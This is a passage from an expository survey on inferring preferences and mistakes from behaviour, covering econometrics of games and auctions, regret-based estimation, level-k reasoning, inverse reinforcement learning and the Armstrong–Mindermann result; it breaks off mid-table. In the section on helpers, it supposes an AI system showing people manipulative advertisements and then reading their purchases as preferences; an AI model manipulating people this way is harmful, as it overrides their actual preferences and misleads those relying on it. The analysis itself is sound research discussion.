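Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer (2007), in *The Identification Power of Equilibrium in Simple Games*, ask what the observer loses by also dropping the assumption of equilibrium. At the first level of rationality, each player takes the best action given some belief about the others, even if that belief is wrong. At the second level, players also expect the others to meet the first-level condition, at the third they expect the others to meet the second, and so on. Game theorists call a strategy rationalisable if it survives every level.

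If we assume only the first level of rationality, a firm that would earn 2 alone may enter or stay out, depending on what it expects its rival to do. Any d above 2, however large, now fits the data on the two firms. If d were 100, both firms might still enter because each wrongly expected the other to stay out. Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer found the same thing in a simulated market. Assuming equilibrium, they could narrow the competitive effects to a small region around the true values. Assuming only the first level of rationality, they could set a lower limit but no upper limit on how much a rival's entry reduces a firm's profit.

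A second level of rationality rules out some of these mistakes. Suppose d is 3 and, alone, A would earn 5 and B would earn 2. B can work out that A will enter whatever B does, so B stays out. When two firms know each other's profits, two levels of rationality allow the same outcomes as Nash equilibrium does if firms may randomise. When they don't know each other's profits, each extra level narrows the range of outcomes. The range shrinks towards the equilibrium answer if there is only one equilibrium, but stays wider if there are several.

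First-price auctions lose much more precision. In the earlier example with three bidders and values spread evenly from 0 to 30, equilibrium implied that a bid of 16 came from someone with a value of 24. The first level of rationality implies only that the value is at least 16. At the second level, bidders know that their rivals won't bid more than the good is worth to them. Someone with a value of 16.5 could then expect to earn at least 0.74 by bidding 11, and so would never bid 16 for a profit of at most 0.5. This argument raises the minimum only to about 16.8, and more levels can never raise it above 24. Nor does any level set a maximum below 30, because a bidder who expects weak competition has reason to bid low. So most of the precision of the equilibrium estimate comes from assuming that bidders have correct beliefs about their rivals.

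### Regret and search advertising

Advertisers who bid to appear beside search results enter a new auction every time someone searches. Rivals and search terms change constantly, and many advertisers leave the bidding to software that learns as it goes, so it is hard to believe that the bids are in equilibrium. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, instead assume that each advertiser has little regret, meaning that its average payoff is not much lower than the best fixed bid would have earned in hindsight. (The 0.1 in the tax example is also a regret, if evasions coincide with inspections no more or less often than chance.) Many simple learning algorithms are guaranteed to reach low regret eventually, even without correct beliefs about rivals.

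In their model, a click is worth a fixed amount v to the advertiser, who pays only when someone clicks. From the auction records, the observer can calculate how many clicks any other fixed bid would have brought and what they would have cost. If regret is at most ε, then for every alternative bid

v × extra clicks ≤ extra cost + ε.

Suppose an advertiser gets 100 clicks a day for $100. A higher bid would have brought 120 clicks for $140, and a lower one 80 clicks for $76. If the advertiser has no regret, the 20 extra clicks can't have been worth more than $40, so the value per click, v, is at most $2. The 20 clicks that the lower bid would have lost must have been worth at least the $24 they cost, so v is at least $1.20. If the advertiser's regret could be as high as $4 a day, the range for v widens to $1.00 to $2.20.

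Sometimes no value is consistent with zero regret. Suppose another advertiser keeps changing its bid and also gets 100 clicks for $100 a day, but a fixed higher bid would have brought 120 clicks for $120, and a fixed lower one 80 clicks for $70. With zero regret, the first comparison implies that v is at most $1, and the second that it is at least $1.50. A single value can fit both comparisons only if regret is at least $5 a day, and at exactly $5 that value must be $1.25.

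Nekipelov and colleagues find every pair of value and regret that fits an advertiser's bids. The pairs form a convex set, which is easy to compute. The estimated set approaches the true one almost as fast as estimates that assume equilibrium.

They applied the method to a week of data from Bing, Microsoft's search engine. They chose nine accounts from one industry whose owners changed their bids often, in some cases several times an hour. Each account contained many listings, each pairing an advertisement with a keyword. For each listing, they chose the single value that required the least regret, with regret measured as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned.

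By this measure, advertisers typically bid about 60% of what a click was worth to them. About 30% of listings had practically no regret or did better than any fixed bid would have. For the others, the smallest regret consistent with the bids was spread fairly evenly between zero and 40%. Nekipelov and colleagues suggest that these advertisers were still learning. Advertisers with higher regret tended to bid a slightly smaller share of their value.

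The 60% figure relies on more than the assumption of low regret. An advertiser who loses 30% of its possible payoff does not have low regret in any ordinary sense, and there is no reason to think the value that requires the least regret is the true one. Nekipelov and colleagues had no record of the advertisers' true values to compare with their estimates, although other researchers have since tested the method in an experiment with known values.

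### Learning every payoff table that fits

With a search advertiser, the observer wants to know only the value of a click. In *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) look for every table of payoffs that fits how two players behave in a game. They ask how many observations this takes if the players repeat the same equilibrium and the observer sees only their actions. An observer who has the whole set can narrow it down later using other knowledge, such as the fact that the game is symmetric.

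If the players are in an exact Nash equilibrium, any finite number of observations may be too few. In one of the paper's examples, the first player chooses between two actions while the second always does the same thing. If the first player always takes action 2, it must be at least as good as action 1, and may be far better. But if the first player takes action 1 even once in a million rounds, the two actions must be equally good. After seeing 1,000 rounds of action 2, an observer can't distinguish these cases, although the payoffs that fit them are very different. Watching for longer doesn't solve the problem, because action 1 might be even rarer.

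Barbara and colleagues therefore assume that the players take each action either never or with at least some minimum probability p. With payoffs scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the number of observations needed is then roughly proportional to

ln(1/δ) / ln(1/(1 − p)) + (n + ln(1/δ)) / ε²,

where n is the number of actions each player has, ε is the largest acceptable error in the payoffs, and δ is the acceptable chance of a larger error. The first term is for finding out which actions the players use. If p is 1%, for example, an action that rare has a 5% chance of not appearing in 298 rounds. The second term is for estimating how often they use them, and halving the acceptable error makes it four times as large. The method simply counts the actions and returns every payoff table for which the observed frequencies would be an equilibrium. Barbara and colleagues prove that no other method can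 do substantially better in the worst case.

Allowing the players small mistakes also solves the problem. In the tax example, exact equilibrium implies that F is 3 if the taxpayer evades once in a thousand returns, but F could be anything from 3 upwards if the taxpayer never evades. If the taxpayer can lose up to 0.1 per return through mistakes, F is at least 2.6 in both cases. It is at most 403 in the first case and has no upper limit in the second, so in practice it hardly matters that the observer can't tell them apart. But the tolerance can't be too small, because in the worst case halving it doubles the number of observations needed.

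### Whether a range can settle a policy question

Even a wide range is enough if every value in it leads to the same decision. If F is between 2.5 and 5, a fine that doubles F will raise it to between 5 and 10. Suppose that inspections stay at 25% and that taxpayers still lose at most 0.1 per return. They can then evade at most 20% of the time if the new F is 5, and about 6% if it is 10. A government that wants to know whether the fine could increase evasion can conclude that it could not. But the range is useless for predicting how far evasion will fall, because anything from no change to full compliance is possible.

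Ciliberto and Tamer used their airline estimates to study the Wright Amendment, a US law that restricted flights from Dallas Love Field airport. They found that repealing it would increase the number of markets that airlines served from there. This shows the direction of the effect, although few people would have expected the opposite. The results were less conclusive in a later study, *Market Structure and Competition in Airline Markets* (Ciliberto, Murry and Tamer, 2020), which added ticket prices to the model and simulated a merger between American and US Airways. The predicted outcome depended on how they modelled the merged airline's characteristics, which a range of payoffs for the two separate airlines cannot determine.

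A narrow range for preferences can also produce a wide range for the policy. In Haile and Tamer's simulations, the bounds on the distribution of values were tight, but those on the best reserve price (the lowest price the seller will accept) were wide. In one case the best price was 42.1, and the bounds ran on average from 28.4 to 67.7. But the seller doesn't need to know exactly which price is best, because when the bounds on values are tight, every price within the range earns nearly as much as the best one.

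Koh (2021), in *Stable Outcomes and Information in Games*, shows how much the width can depend on a single assumption. Koh studied where McDonald's and Burger King had outlets in 2010 across 54,940 urban US census tracts (small neighbourhoods). Koh assumes that neither chain would want to change its decision after seeing the other's, and varies the assumption about what the chains know about the part of a location's profitability that is missing from the data. The table gives 95% confidence ranges for two effects on profit, measured in standard deviations of that missing part.

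| What the chains know | Effect of Burger King's presence on McDonald's | Effect of poor local access to healthy food on either chain |
|---|---|---|
| No assumption | −1.83 to 1.62 | −0.71 to 1.31 |
| McDonald's knows its own profitability, Burger King may not | −0.89 to −0.14 | 0.25 to 0.54 |
| Each knows at least its own profitability | No payoffs fit | No payoffs fit |

With no assumption about information, we can't even tell whether a competitor hurts business. The last row includes the assumptions economists usually make, and under them no payoffs fit the data. Those assumptions may be wrong, or the assumed form of the payoffs may be. It is useful to know that nothing fits, because a method that always returns the best-fitting answer would have returned one here too.

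We can determine the direction of both effects only under the assumption in the middle row. That assumption has some independent support, because rival restaurants are known to have opened next to McDonald's to take advantage of its market research. Without such support, an observer who tried several assumptions and kept the one that gave a usable answer would lose much of the credibility that ranges are meant to provide.

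## Estimating an agent's mistakes together with its preferences

Random noise and a small tolerance for losses don't account for someone who makes the same mistake every time. As Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) point out in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, a model can predict very well that someone will smoke every day without capturing that person's desire to quit. Some researchers in economics and AI therefore try to estimate people's mistakes along with their preferences.

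In the tax example, an observer can mistake a false belief for a different preference. If taxpayers believe the inspector visits 50% of the time but the true rate is 25%, they are indifferent between evading and complying when F is 1, not 3. In general, a taxpayer who believes the inspection rate is q is indifferent at F = (1 − q)/q. Every such pair of q and F fits the same behaviour, so an observer who wants to estimate both needs a further assumption or more data.

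### Levels of reasoning

One solution is to assume a model of how people form their beliefs. In a level-k model, players reason only a few steps ahead. A level-0 player doesn't reason and is usually assumed to act at random. Each higher level takes the best action against the level below it. A level-1 taxpayer assumes the inspector decides by tossing a coin, which produces the mistaken 50% above. He therefore evades if F is below 1 and complies if it is higher. A level-1 inspector expects half of all taxpayers to evade, and always visits if a catch is worth more than twice the cost of a visit. In that case, a level-2 taxpayer expects a visit and always complies. So if F were 0.5 for everyone, a population with 20% at level 1 and 80% at level 2 would evade 20% of the time.

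Cognitive hierarchy models are similar, but each player expects to meet a mixture of all the lower levels. A taxpayer who thought that half of inspectors toss coins and the rest always visit would expect an inspection 75% of the time, and would be indifferent at F = 1/3.

*Level-k Auctions* (Crawford and Iriberri, 2007) uses level-k to explain why people in experiments often bid more than they would in equilibrium. In one type of auction, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, and the good is worth the same unknown amount to everyone. Suppose there are four bidders, each with a private estimate that is equally likely to be anywhere within 12 of the true value. In equilibrium, everyone bids 6 less than their estimate to allow for the winner's curse. A level-1 bidder thinks that rivals bid at random, so beating them gives no information about the good, and this bidder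 bids the full estimate. A level-2 bidder expects rivals to bid their full estimates, so winning with a bid below their own estimate would mean that every rival's estimate was even lower than that bid. This bidder overcorrects and bids 8 less than their estimate.

An observer who assumed equilibrium could explain the level-1 bids only by attributing to the bidders preferences they don't have. For example, the bidders would make the same bids in equilibrium if winning gave each of them enjoyment worth 6.

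Crawford and Iriberri fitted a mixture of levels, with logit noise, to the early bids of 142 inexperienced participants in four experiments. They classified between 59% and 65% of participants in three experiments as level-1 bidders who expect rivals to bid at random, but only 21% in the fourth. The level-k model fitted better than quantal response equilibrium in the one experiment where bidders knew their own values. In two of the three experiments where the item had a common value, it also fitted better than cursed equilibrium, in which bidders predict their rivals' bids correctly but underestimate how much those bids depend on what the rivals know.

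The experimenters had set the values themselves, so Crawford and Iriberri had to estimate only the mistakes. Outside a laboratory, an observer who doesn't know the values would have to rely on the assumption about level 0 to separate the values from the bidders' beliefs. Sometimes this assumption makes no difference. In the earlier first-price auctions with three bidders and values spread evenly from 0 to 30, a level-1 bidder thinks that rivals' bids go up to 30 rather than 20. The best bid is still two thirds of the value, so the equilibrium formula gives the right values even though the bidders' beliefs are wrong.

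*Going... going... wrong* (Rasooly, 2022) objects that Crawford and Iriberri's data from private-value auctions could hardly distinguish level-k from equilibrium, because both predict nearly the same bids. Rasooly therefore ran auctions where the predictions are very different. In one type, everyone pays their bid whether they win or not. Suppose there are two bidders, all bids are whole numbers from 0 to 15, and the good is worth 12 to a level-1 bidder. Against a rival who bids at random, raising the bid by 1 increases the chance of winning by 1/16, which is worth 0.75 but costs 1, so the best bid is 0. Level 2 then bids 1 and level 3 bids 2, while in equilibrium the bidders who value the good most bid about half of what it is worth to them.

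Participants bid far more than level 1 to 3 players would, and equilibrium predicted their bids better. Fitting the bids without a limit on the levels typically produced estimates of 30 to 35, which is more steps than anyone plausibly reasons ahead. Participants' levels in the auctions also had almost no relation to their levels in a simpler game that does prompt this kind of reasoning. If people's levels change from game to game, an observer can't measure them in one game and use them to infer payoffs in another.

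### Firms with wrong beliefs about their rivals

Firms are more likely to misjudge their rivals in new markets and after changes in regulation. *Identification of Firms' Beliefs in Structural Models of Market Competition* (Aguirregabiria, 2020) lists studies that found biased beliefs after the deregulation of US telecommunications, in the British and Texan electricity markets, and in the early years of fast food in the UK.

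In the fast-food study, *Identification and Estimation of Dynamic Games*, Aguirregabiria and Magesan (2020) show how to estimate profits and beliefs together without assuming how firms reason. Like Bajari and colleagues' method for entry games, theirs needs an exclusion restriction. For this they use the rival's store network from the previous year. A chain's existing stores affect the cost of opening another, so a firm can use its rival's old network to predict where the rival will expand. They assume that the old network has no other effect on the firm's profit.

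A simplified version with a single period shows how this works. Suppose the firm follows logit choice, and its log-odds of opening a store are π − d × B. Here π is its profit without a rival, d is the amount it loses if the rival opens too, and B is the probability it assigns to the rival's opening. The observer sees these frequencies:

| Distance from the rival's existing stores | Rival opens | Firm opens | Firm's log-odds |
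|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 80% | 23% | −1.2 |
| Medium | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Far | 10% | 60% | 0.4 |

If the firm's beliefs were correct at every distance, its log-odds would rise in proportion to the fall in the rival's probability of opening. Between near and medium distances, that probability falls by 30 percentage points and the log-odds rise by 1.2. The next fall, of 40 points, should raise them by 1.6, but they rise by only 0.4. The firm's beliefs about its rival must therefore be wrong at one or more distances.

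The exclusion restriction is enough for this test, but to estimate the profits, the observer also needs to know the firm's beliefs in a few places. Aguirregabiria and Magesan assume that firms have correct beliefs about markets close to the rival's network, but may be wrong about unexplored markets further away. If the first two rows of the table reflect correct beliefs, then π − 0.8d = −1.2 and π − 0.5d = 0, so d is 4 and π is 2. In the far markets, 2 − 4B = 0.4, so the firm thinks the rival will open 40% of the time, but the rival actually opens 10% of the time.

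Aguirregabiria and Magesan found significant evidence of biased beliefs in their data. The reliability of the estimated profits depends on how accurately firms judge the nearby markets. If the firm in the example expected its rival to open in 70% of the nearby markets rather than 80%, the true d would be 6, not 4. Aguirregabiria also considers cases where researchers have data on prices and quantities. These data can identify revenues or costs separately, which leaves less to infer from the firms' choices.

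### Asking people what they expect

Charles Manski has long argued that economists should measure people's beliefs by asking them for probabilities, instead of assuming that those beliefs are correct. A single survey question about the chance of an inspection could be enough to work out F in the tax example. Aguirregabiria and Magesan's method can also use such answers in place of the assumption that firms are right about nearby markets. The method needs answers for only a few values of the excluded variable, so researchers wouldn't have to ask about every market.

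This approach assumes that people act on the beliefs they report. Someone who answers "50%" may have no idea, and evaders may not want to discuss the subject honestly. Small errors can also change the estimate a lot when the probabilities are low. If a taxpayer reports 5% but acts on a belief of 10%, the true F is 9 rather than 19.

### Competition or cooperation

An observer who wrongly assumes that firms are competing will misestimate their payoffs, even if the firms make no mistakes. In the earlier entry example, two firms each earned −1, 2 or 5 from entering a market alone, and each earned 3 less if both entered. If each would earn 5 alone, competing firms both enter. Firms that maximise their joint profit never both enter, because even then one firm alone earns 5 and the two together would earn only 4. An observer who assumed competition would see no towns with both firms and conclude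 that a rival's entry lowers each firm's profit by at least 5.

Aradillas-Lopez (2025), in *Estimation and inference in discrete games with uncertain behavior*, allows firms to compete in some markets and cooperate in others. The expected number of entrants is then an average of the predictions of the competitive and cooperative models, weighted by the probability of cooperation. Both models predict the same share of markets with no entrants (one in nine in the example), so this share helps identify what a firm would earn alone. How often both firms enter then helps separate cooperation from the effects of competition, provided the firms compete at least sometimes.

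The method also requires a variable that accounts for any link between the firms' payoffs and whether they cooperate. If this variable is market size, for example, then among towns of the same size, the firms must be equally likely to cooperate whether their costs are high or low. A researcher can test whether a proposed variable is consistent with the data.

Aradillas-Lopez applied the method to Lowe's and Home Depot, the two largest US home improvement chains, and found evidence of both kinds of behaviour, with less cooperation in larger markets. But the method can distinguish only between the kinds of behaviour that the researcher lists in advance. If the two chains had stayed out of each other's markets because they overestimated each other's plans, the method could have misclassified this as cooperation.

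### Temptation and false beliefs

AI researchers have mostly studied mistakes in planning. For example, many people would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days, but take the $100 when the thirtieth day arrives. Hyperbolic discounting can explain this reversal, but exponential discounting can't. Hyperbolic discounting divides the value of a reward t steps away by 1 + kt, where a higher k means more impatience, so a one-day delay starting today reduces a reward's value much more than one starting in a month.

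*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising at the next step has a reward of −16, and enjoying the results at the step after that has a reward of 30. Going home is worth 0. If k is 1, the plan to join and exercise is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. But once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so going home is better. A naive agent doesn't foresee this change of mind, so it joins but never exercises, while a sophisticated agent foresees it and never joins. An observer who assumed exponential discounting would have to conclude that joining has no negative reward for the naive agent.

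Evans and colleagues use Bayesian inference to estimate preferences, beliefs and discounting together. Their prior assigns a probability to every combination of utilities, beliefs, impatience, logit precision and type of agent (consistent, naive or sophisticated). For each combination, they calculate how likely the observed actions would be and multiply that likelihood by the combination's prior probability. They then rescale the results to add up to one.

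In one of their examples, someone takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way. A person who had wanted doughnuts from the start would have gone to a nearer branch. Unless the choices are very noisy, the method infers a naive agent who likes the café more than the doughnuts, but not by enough to resist temptation. Another person reaches the café by a longer route that doesn't pass the doughnut shop. This could be a sophisticated agent avoiding temptation, but the route also passes a closed noodle shop, and the person may have gone there first without knowing it was closed. The method calculates a probability for each explanation.

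Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's. When 120 participants knew that the agent was well informed and had gone to the café before, they rated temptation as the most plausible explanation. In another test, the agent chose doughnuts twice and the café once. The method gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café, while a model without temptation inferred a preference for doughnuts. Of 50 participants, 54% also thought that the agent preferred the café, but with a margin of error of 7 points, this is hardly different from an even split. The agents were also imaginary, so even close agreement would show only that the method's inferences match people's, not that they are correct. With so few observed actions, the inferences depend heavily on the prior and on which biases the researcher includes.

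### What hyperbolic discounting leaves open

Even an observer who knows exactly how someone discounts may not learn enough to say what would be best for them. Skalse and Abate prove that if a naive or sophisticated agent follows logit choice, its choices leave one number undetermined for each state, as an exponential discounter's choices do.

In the gym example, suppose the agent is naive and has a precision of 1. It joins 73% of the time and, after joining, exercises 27% of the time. The rewards given earlier produce these frequencies, but so do rewards of 1 for joining, −1 for exercising and 0 for the results. The two sets of rewards support opposite advice about exercising. Someone who gave every step equal weight would join and exercise under the original rewards, for a total of 13, but would join and go home under the alternative rewards, for a total of 1 instead of 0.

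Skalse and Abate prove that this ambiguity arises in almost any decision problem that is certain to end within a fixed number of steps, as long as the agent's discounting over the first step differs from the exponential discounting used to judge what is best. Every reward function then has a counterpart that produces the same behaviour but has different optimal policies under exponential discounting. So we can't tell from behaviour alone whether members who skip the gym are giving in to temptation or sensibly avoiding pointless exercise. Outside information can help. If the observer knows that joining has a reward of −1 and going home is worth 0, only the original rewards fit the gym example.

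A bias can even be useful to an observer who knows about it. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent keeps away from a dangerous hole whatever the rewards are, so the observer learns nothing about them from its path. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so the observer can tell which reward is larger.

### Learning the planning process from data

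A person may make mistakes that no researcher has thought to include in a model. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The student underestimated the work, but a researcher whose model allows only for hyperbolic discounting might infer that the student enjoys writing late at night. Shah and colleagues therefore tried to learn an agent's whole planning process from data.

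They trained a neural network to take a map and a set of rewards and predict what an agent would do. To infer unknown rewards, they kept the map and the observed actions fixed and adjusted the rewards until the network's predictions matched the actions. They tested this on simulated agents moving around random grids in which seven squares had rewards or penalties. One agent planned perfectly, two discounted hyperbolically, one looked only a few steps ahead, and two misjudged the risk of slipping off course. Each also had a version with logit noise, for a total of twelve agents.

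This approach still needs assumptions. Shah and colleagues assumed that an agent plans in the same way on every map. That assumption isn't enough on its own, because an agent that maximises one set of rewards behaves exactly like an agent that minimises the opposite set. So in one version of the method, they gave the network the true rewards for 7,000 of the 8,000 demonstrations. In the other, they gave it none but assumed that the agents were close to optimal, so they first trained the network on simulated perfect planners.

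They scored each method by the reward a perfect planner would earn using the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum possible. The table gives averages calculated from their results for the six agents without noise and the six with it.

| Method | Agents without noise | Agents with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes perfect planning | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes logit choice | 75% | 85% |
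| Learned planner, some rewards known | 87% | 92% |
| Learned planner, no rewards known | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planning algorithm, no learned biases | 96% | 48% |

Both learned planners did better than either fixed assumption when averaged over all the agents. Shah and colleagues were still pessimistic, because the network is only an approximate planner. For the agent that planned perfectly, an exact planning algorithm scored 98% and the learned planners about 87%, and they thought this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases. In the table, this is true for agents without noise, including the biased ones, but not for noisy agents, where the exact algorithm did much worse. Shah and colleagues suggest that systematic biases did little harm in some cases because a biased agent often still reached the best square, and identifying that square is enough for a perfect planner to earn most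 of the available reward.

Without the initial training on perfect planners, the version without known rewards scored only about 3%, so it depended on the assumption that agents are nearly optimal. The version with known rewards doesn't need that assumption, but applying it to people would require many tasks where researchers already know what those people want. People would also have to make the same kinds of mistakes in those tasks as in the ones where their preferences are unknown. Shah and colleagues consider this a strong assumption because people may use different mental shortcuts for different tasks.

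## The argument that behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences

Shah and colleagues could learn an agent's planning process only by assuming that they knew some of its rewards or that the agent was close to optimal. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Without one, even an observer who knows exactly what a person would do in every situation can't work out what that person wants.

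They describe a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function is what the person wants, and the planner is whatever turns a reward function into a policy, including all the person's intelligence, false beliefs and biases. The observer knows the policy and looks for a planner and a reward function that together produce it. As earlier sections described, rewards can be ambiguous even when the observer knows the planner, but here the planner is unknown too.

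### Any reward fits any behaviour

For any policy and any reward, there is a planner that maps the reward to the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial, since one such planner simply produces the observed policy whatever the reward is.

Suppose a taxpayer evades whenever the inspection rate is below 25% and complies whenever it is higher. The table gives six explanations that fit this behaviour at every inspection rate. The last column shows which action would be better for the taxpayer if each explanation were true.

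| Explanation | Taxpayer's payoffs | How the taxpayer chooses | Better action at a 10% inspection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Complying 0, escaping 1, getting caught −3 | Takes the best action | Evade |
| Overconfident | Complying 0, escaping 1, getting caught −19 | Thinks inspections are a fifth as common as they are, then takes the action that seems best | Comply |
| Reversed | Complying 0, escaping −1, getting caught 3 | Takes the worst action | Comply |
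| Indifferent | Always 0 | Follows the rule whatever the payoffs | Neither |
| Greedy | 1 for following the rule, 0 for breaking it | Takes the action with the highest immediate payoff | Evade |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for following the rule, 0 for breaking it | Takes the action with the lowest immediate payoff | Comply |

Armstrong and Mindermann call explanations like the last three degenerate. Anyone can construct them for any behaviour without knowing anything about the person. The earlier example of the manager who simply likes replacing worn engines was a case of the greedy explanation. The indifferent and greedy taxpayers never make a mistake, while every choice the anti-greedy taxpayer makes is one.

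Armstrong and Mindermann see this as an instance of David Hume's claim that we can't derive what ought to be from what is. The policy describes what the person does, but deciding which parts of it are mistakes requires a judgement about what the person ought to have done.

### How badly a helper could do

An AI system that acts on someone's behalf might try to hedge between the possible rewards. Suppose it has to choose between two actions, one worth 1 to the person and the other −1, and doesn't know which is which. If it takes the first action with probability x, its regret (measured against the best policy for the true reward) is 2(1 − x) if the first action is the good one and 2x if the second is. These add up to 2, so at least one of them must be 1 or more. The system can limit its regret to 1 by tossing a coin, but it can't guarantee less.

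Tom Everitt and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2017, for a related problem in which a system sees a corrupted version of its reward. Whatever policy the system follows, there is some reward for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. As in the example, the system's regret under any reward and its regret under the exact opposite reward add up to a fixed total, so it can't make both small.

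This is a worst case. If few people want the opposite of what they seem to want, a system that takes their behaviour at face value will usually do much better. But the system can't learn from behaviour how rare such people are, because they act like everyone else.

The ambiguity is more dangerous if the system can influence the person. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they like the products. But the advertisements may have led people to act against their preferences. A system that maximises expected reward may even have an incentive to manipulate people if it assigns some small probability to the hypothesis that whatever they do afterwards is what they want.

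### Why a preference for simple explanations does not help

Any finite set of data fits many scientific theories, so scientists usually prefer simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether the same preference for simplicity would pick out the right planner and reward. They measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

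Applying the planner to the reward produces the policy and takes very little code, so no explanation that fits can be much simpler than the policy. But the degenerate explanations are hardly more complex than the policy. Describing the greedy taxpayer takes the code for the rule and perhaps one more line that gives a payoff of 1 for following it. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that all three degenerate explanations are within a small constant, in complexity, of the simplest explanation that fits. They also prove that reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward changes complexity by at most a small constant. Simplicity therefore gives an observer little reason to think that the taxpayer is rational rather than reversed.

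Both results depend on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the correct explanation is the single character 0 and every other explanation is enormously long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding the action with the highest reward, take little code. This requirement seems fair, but what makes a language reasonable in general is an old open question.

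A "small constant" difference in code length can still make a large difference in probability. The usual way to turn simplicity into a probability is to halve the probability for every extra bit of code, so an explanation that is ten bits shorter is about a thousand times as probable. Whether the true reward or its opposite gets that advantage could depend on whether the programming language makes it easier to maximise rewards or to minimise costs.

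The argument so far shows only that simplicity doesn't clearly favour the right explanation. To show that it favours a wrong one, Armstrong and Mindermann must also show that the reasonable explanation, meaning one that people would accept, is much more complex than the degenerate ones. They conjecture that it is, but their arguments are mostly qualitative, because a precise definition of "reasonable" would already solve the problem. They argue that human biases are very detailed. In an experiment by Dan Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently larger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable explanation would have to specify the size of this bias for every good and every person. They also note that judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, and that people have looked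 for a simple theory of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one.

This is the weakest part of the argument. The policy already contains every effect of those digits on what people pay, so the detail makes the policy complex too. The reasonable explanation might not need more code than the policy does. The shortest program that reproduces a chess player's moves could well consist of the goal of winning and a flawed method of searching for good moves. If people are like this, the shortest version of each degenerate explanation would contain the reasonable one plus a little extra code. The best counterargument is that a reasonable explanation also determines which choices are mistakes, and nobody knows a short program that can work this out from the policy. Even if the conjecture is false, an observer can't rely on simplicity to rule out the reversed explanation.

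A similar argument seems to apply to physics, since a physicist could put the entire history of the universe into the initial conditions and adopt laws that do nothing. Few people think this stops physicists from learning the laws of nature. One difference is that a physicist who could predict the result of every possible experiment would have little left to find out, while an observer who could predict every choice a person would make still wouldn't know how to help them.

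Other measures of simplicity don't help much. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the indifferent explanation still does well if we also count the program's running time, and that with some adjustments so do the other two. Limiting only the reward's complexity favours the indifferent explanation, whose reward is always zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity favours the greedy ones. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would still allow a taxpayer who is indifferent in odd-numbered years and greedy in even-numbered ones.

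### Choices that reveal mistakes

Economists have a parallel argument that applies even to people who never make mistakes. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Choices, situations, and happiness*, consider someone who always shares money when she can. She may enjoy sharing, or she may share only because she would feel guilty if she refused, and would be happier if she never had the opportunity. We can't find out which by offering her a way to avoid the situation, because taking it would be another way of refusing to share. Kőszegi and Rabin prove that if people's satisfaction can depend on the options they turn down, any choices are consistent with any situation being the best one for them. A later paper, *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, calls this the Non-Comparability Problem, because making a choice yourself can feel different from having a planner make it for you.

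Kőszegi and Rabin think that every theory needs some assumptions that choices can't test, but that sensible ones can allow an observer to infer both preferences and mistakes from choices. Their example in *Mistakes in Choice-Based Welfare Analysis* is a woman who bets on a fair coin. Before seeing any flips, she prefers a bet that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails to one that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails. After three heads in a row, she prefers the second bet. If she values money equally however the coin lands, she must believe that tails is more likely than heads. After three tails, she makes the opposite mistake and believes that heads is more likely. This is the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a coin is "due" to land on the other side.

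Knowing this, the observer can learn about her other preferences. After three heads, she would rather have 4 apples on heads and 4 oranges on tails than 5 oranges on heads and 5 apples on tails. Since she thinks tails is more likely, she is giving up a good chance of 5 apples for the same chance of 4 oranges, so she must like oranges more.

Someone who insists that she is rational could reply that she enjoys betting that the coin will land differently from last time, and her bets could not refute this. Kőszegi and Rabin point out that a rational model with sufficiently odd preferences can reproduce any pattern of behaviour and well-being. They prefer to explain her bets by the gambler's fallacy because that explanation is more natural and applies to other situations. It also lets us learn which fruit she likes, which a taste for betting on changes would not.

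Sometimes it is clear that a person has made a mistake but not what the mistake is. *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) describes a pregnant woman who wants to give birth without anaesthetic and predicts that she will, but asks for it during labour. She may have underestimated the pain, in which case she should get the anaesthetic. Or she may have a problem with self-control, in which case it would be better to hold her to her earlier choice.

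Kőszegi and Rabin suggest looking for other behaviour that the two theories predict differently. There is good evidence that people sometimes underestimate future cravings. Louis Giordano and colleagues asked long-term heroin addicts how much they would pay for a future dose of a heroin substitute, and those who had no craving at the time offered significantly less than those who did. Since the future situation was the same for both groups, this is hard to explain unless some of the addicts misjudged how much they would value the dose. But applying the finding to childbirth requires assuming that people misjudge pain in the same way as they misjudge cravings.

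### Ranking options only where choices agree

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) avoid these disputes by ranking options directly by people's choices, without asking what people really want. Option x ranks above option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available, in any frame. A frame is a feature of the situation, such as the default option or the order of a list, that may affect the choice but that the observer considers irrelevant to what is good for the person.

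Suppose a taxpayer can pay all at once, in instalments for a small fee, or late with a surcharge. The tax authority has three versions of the form, each emphasising something different, and the taxpayer's preferences depend on which version they see.

| What the form emphasises | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
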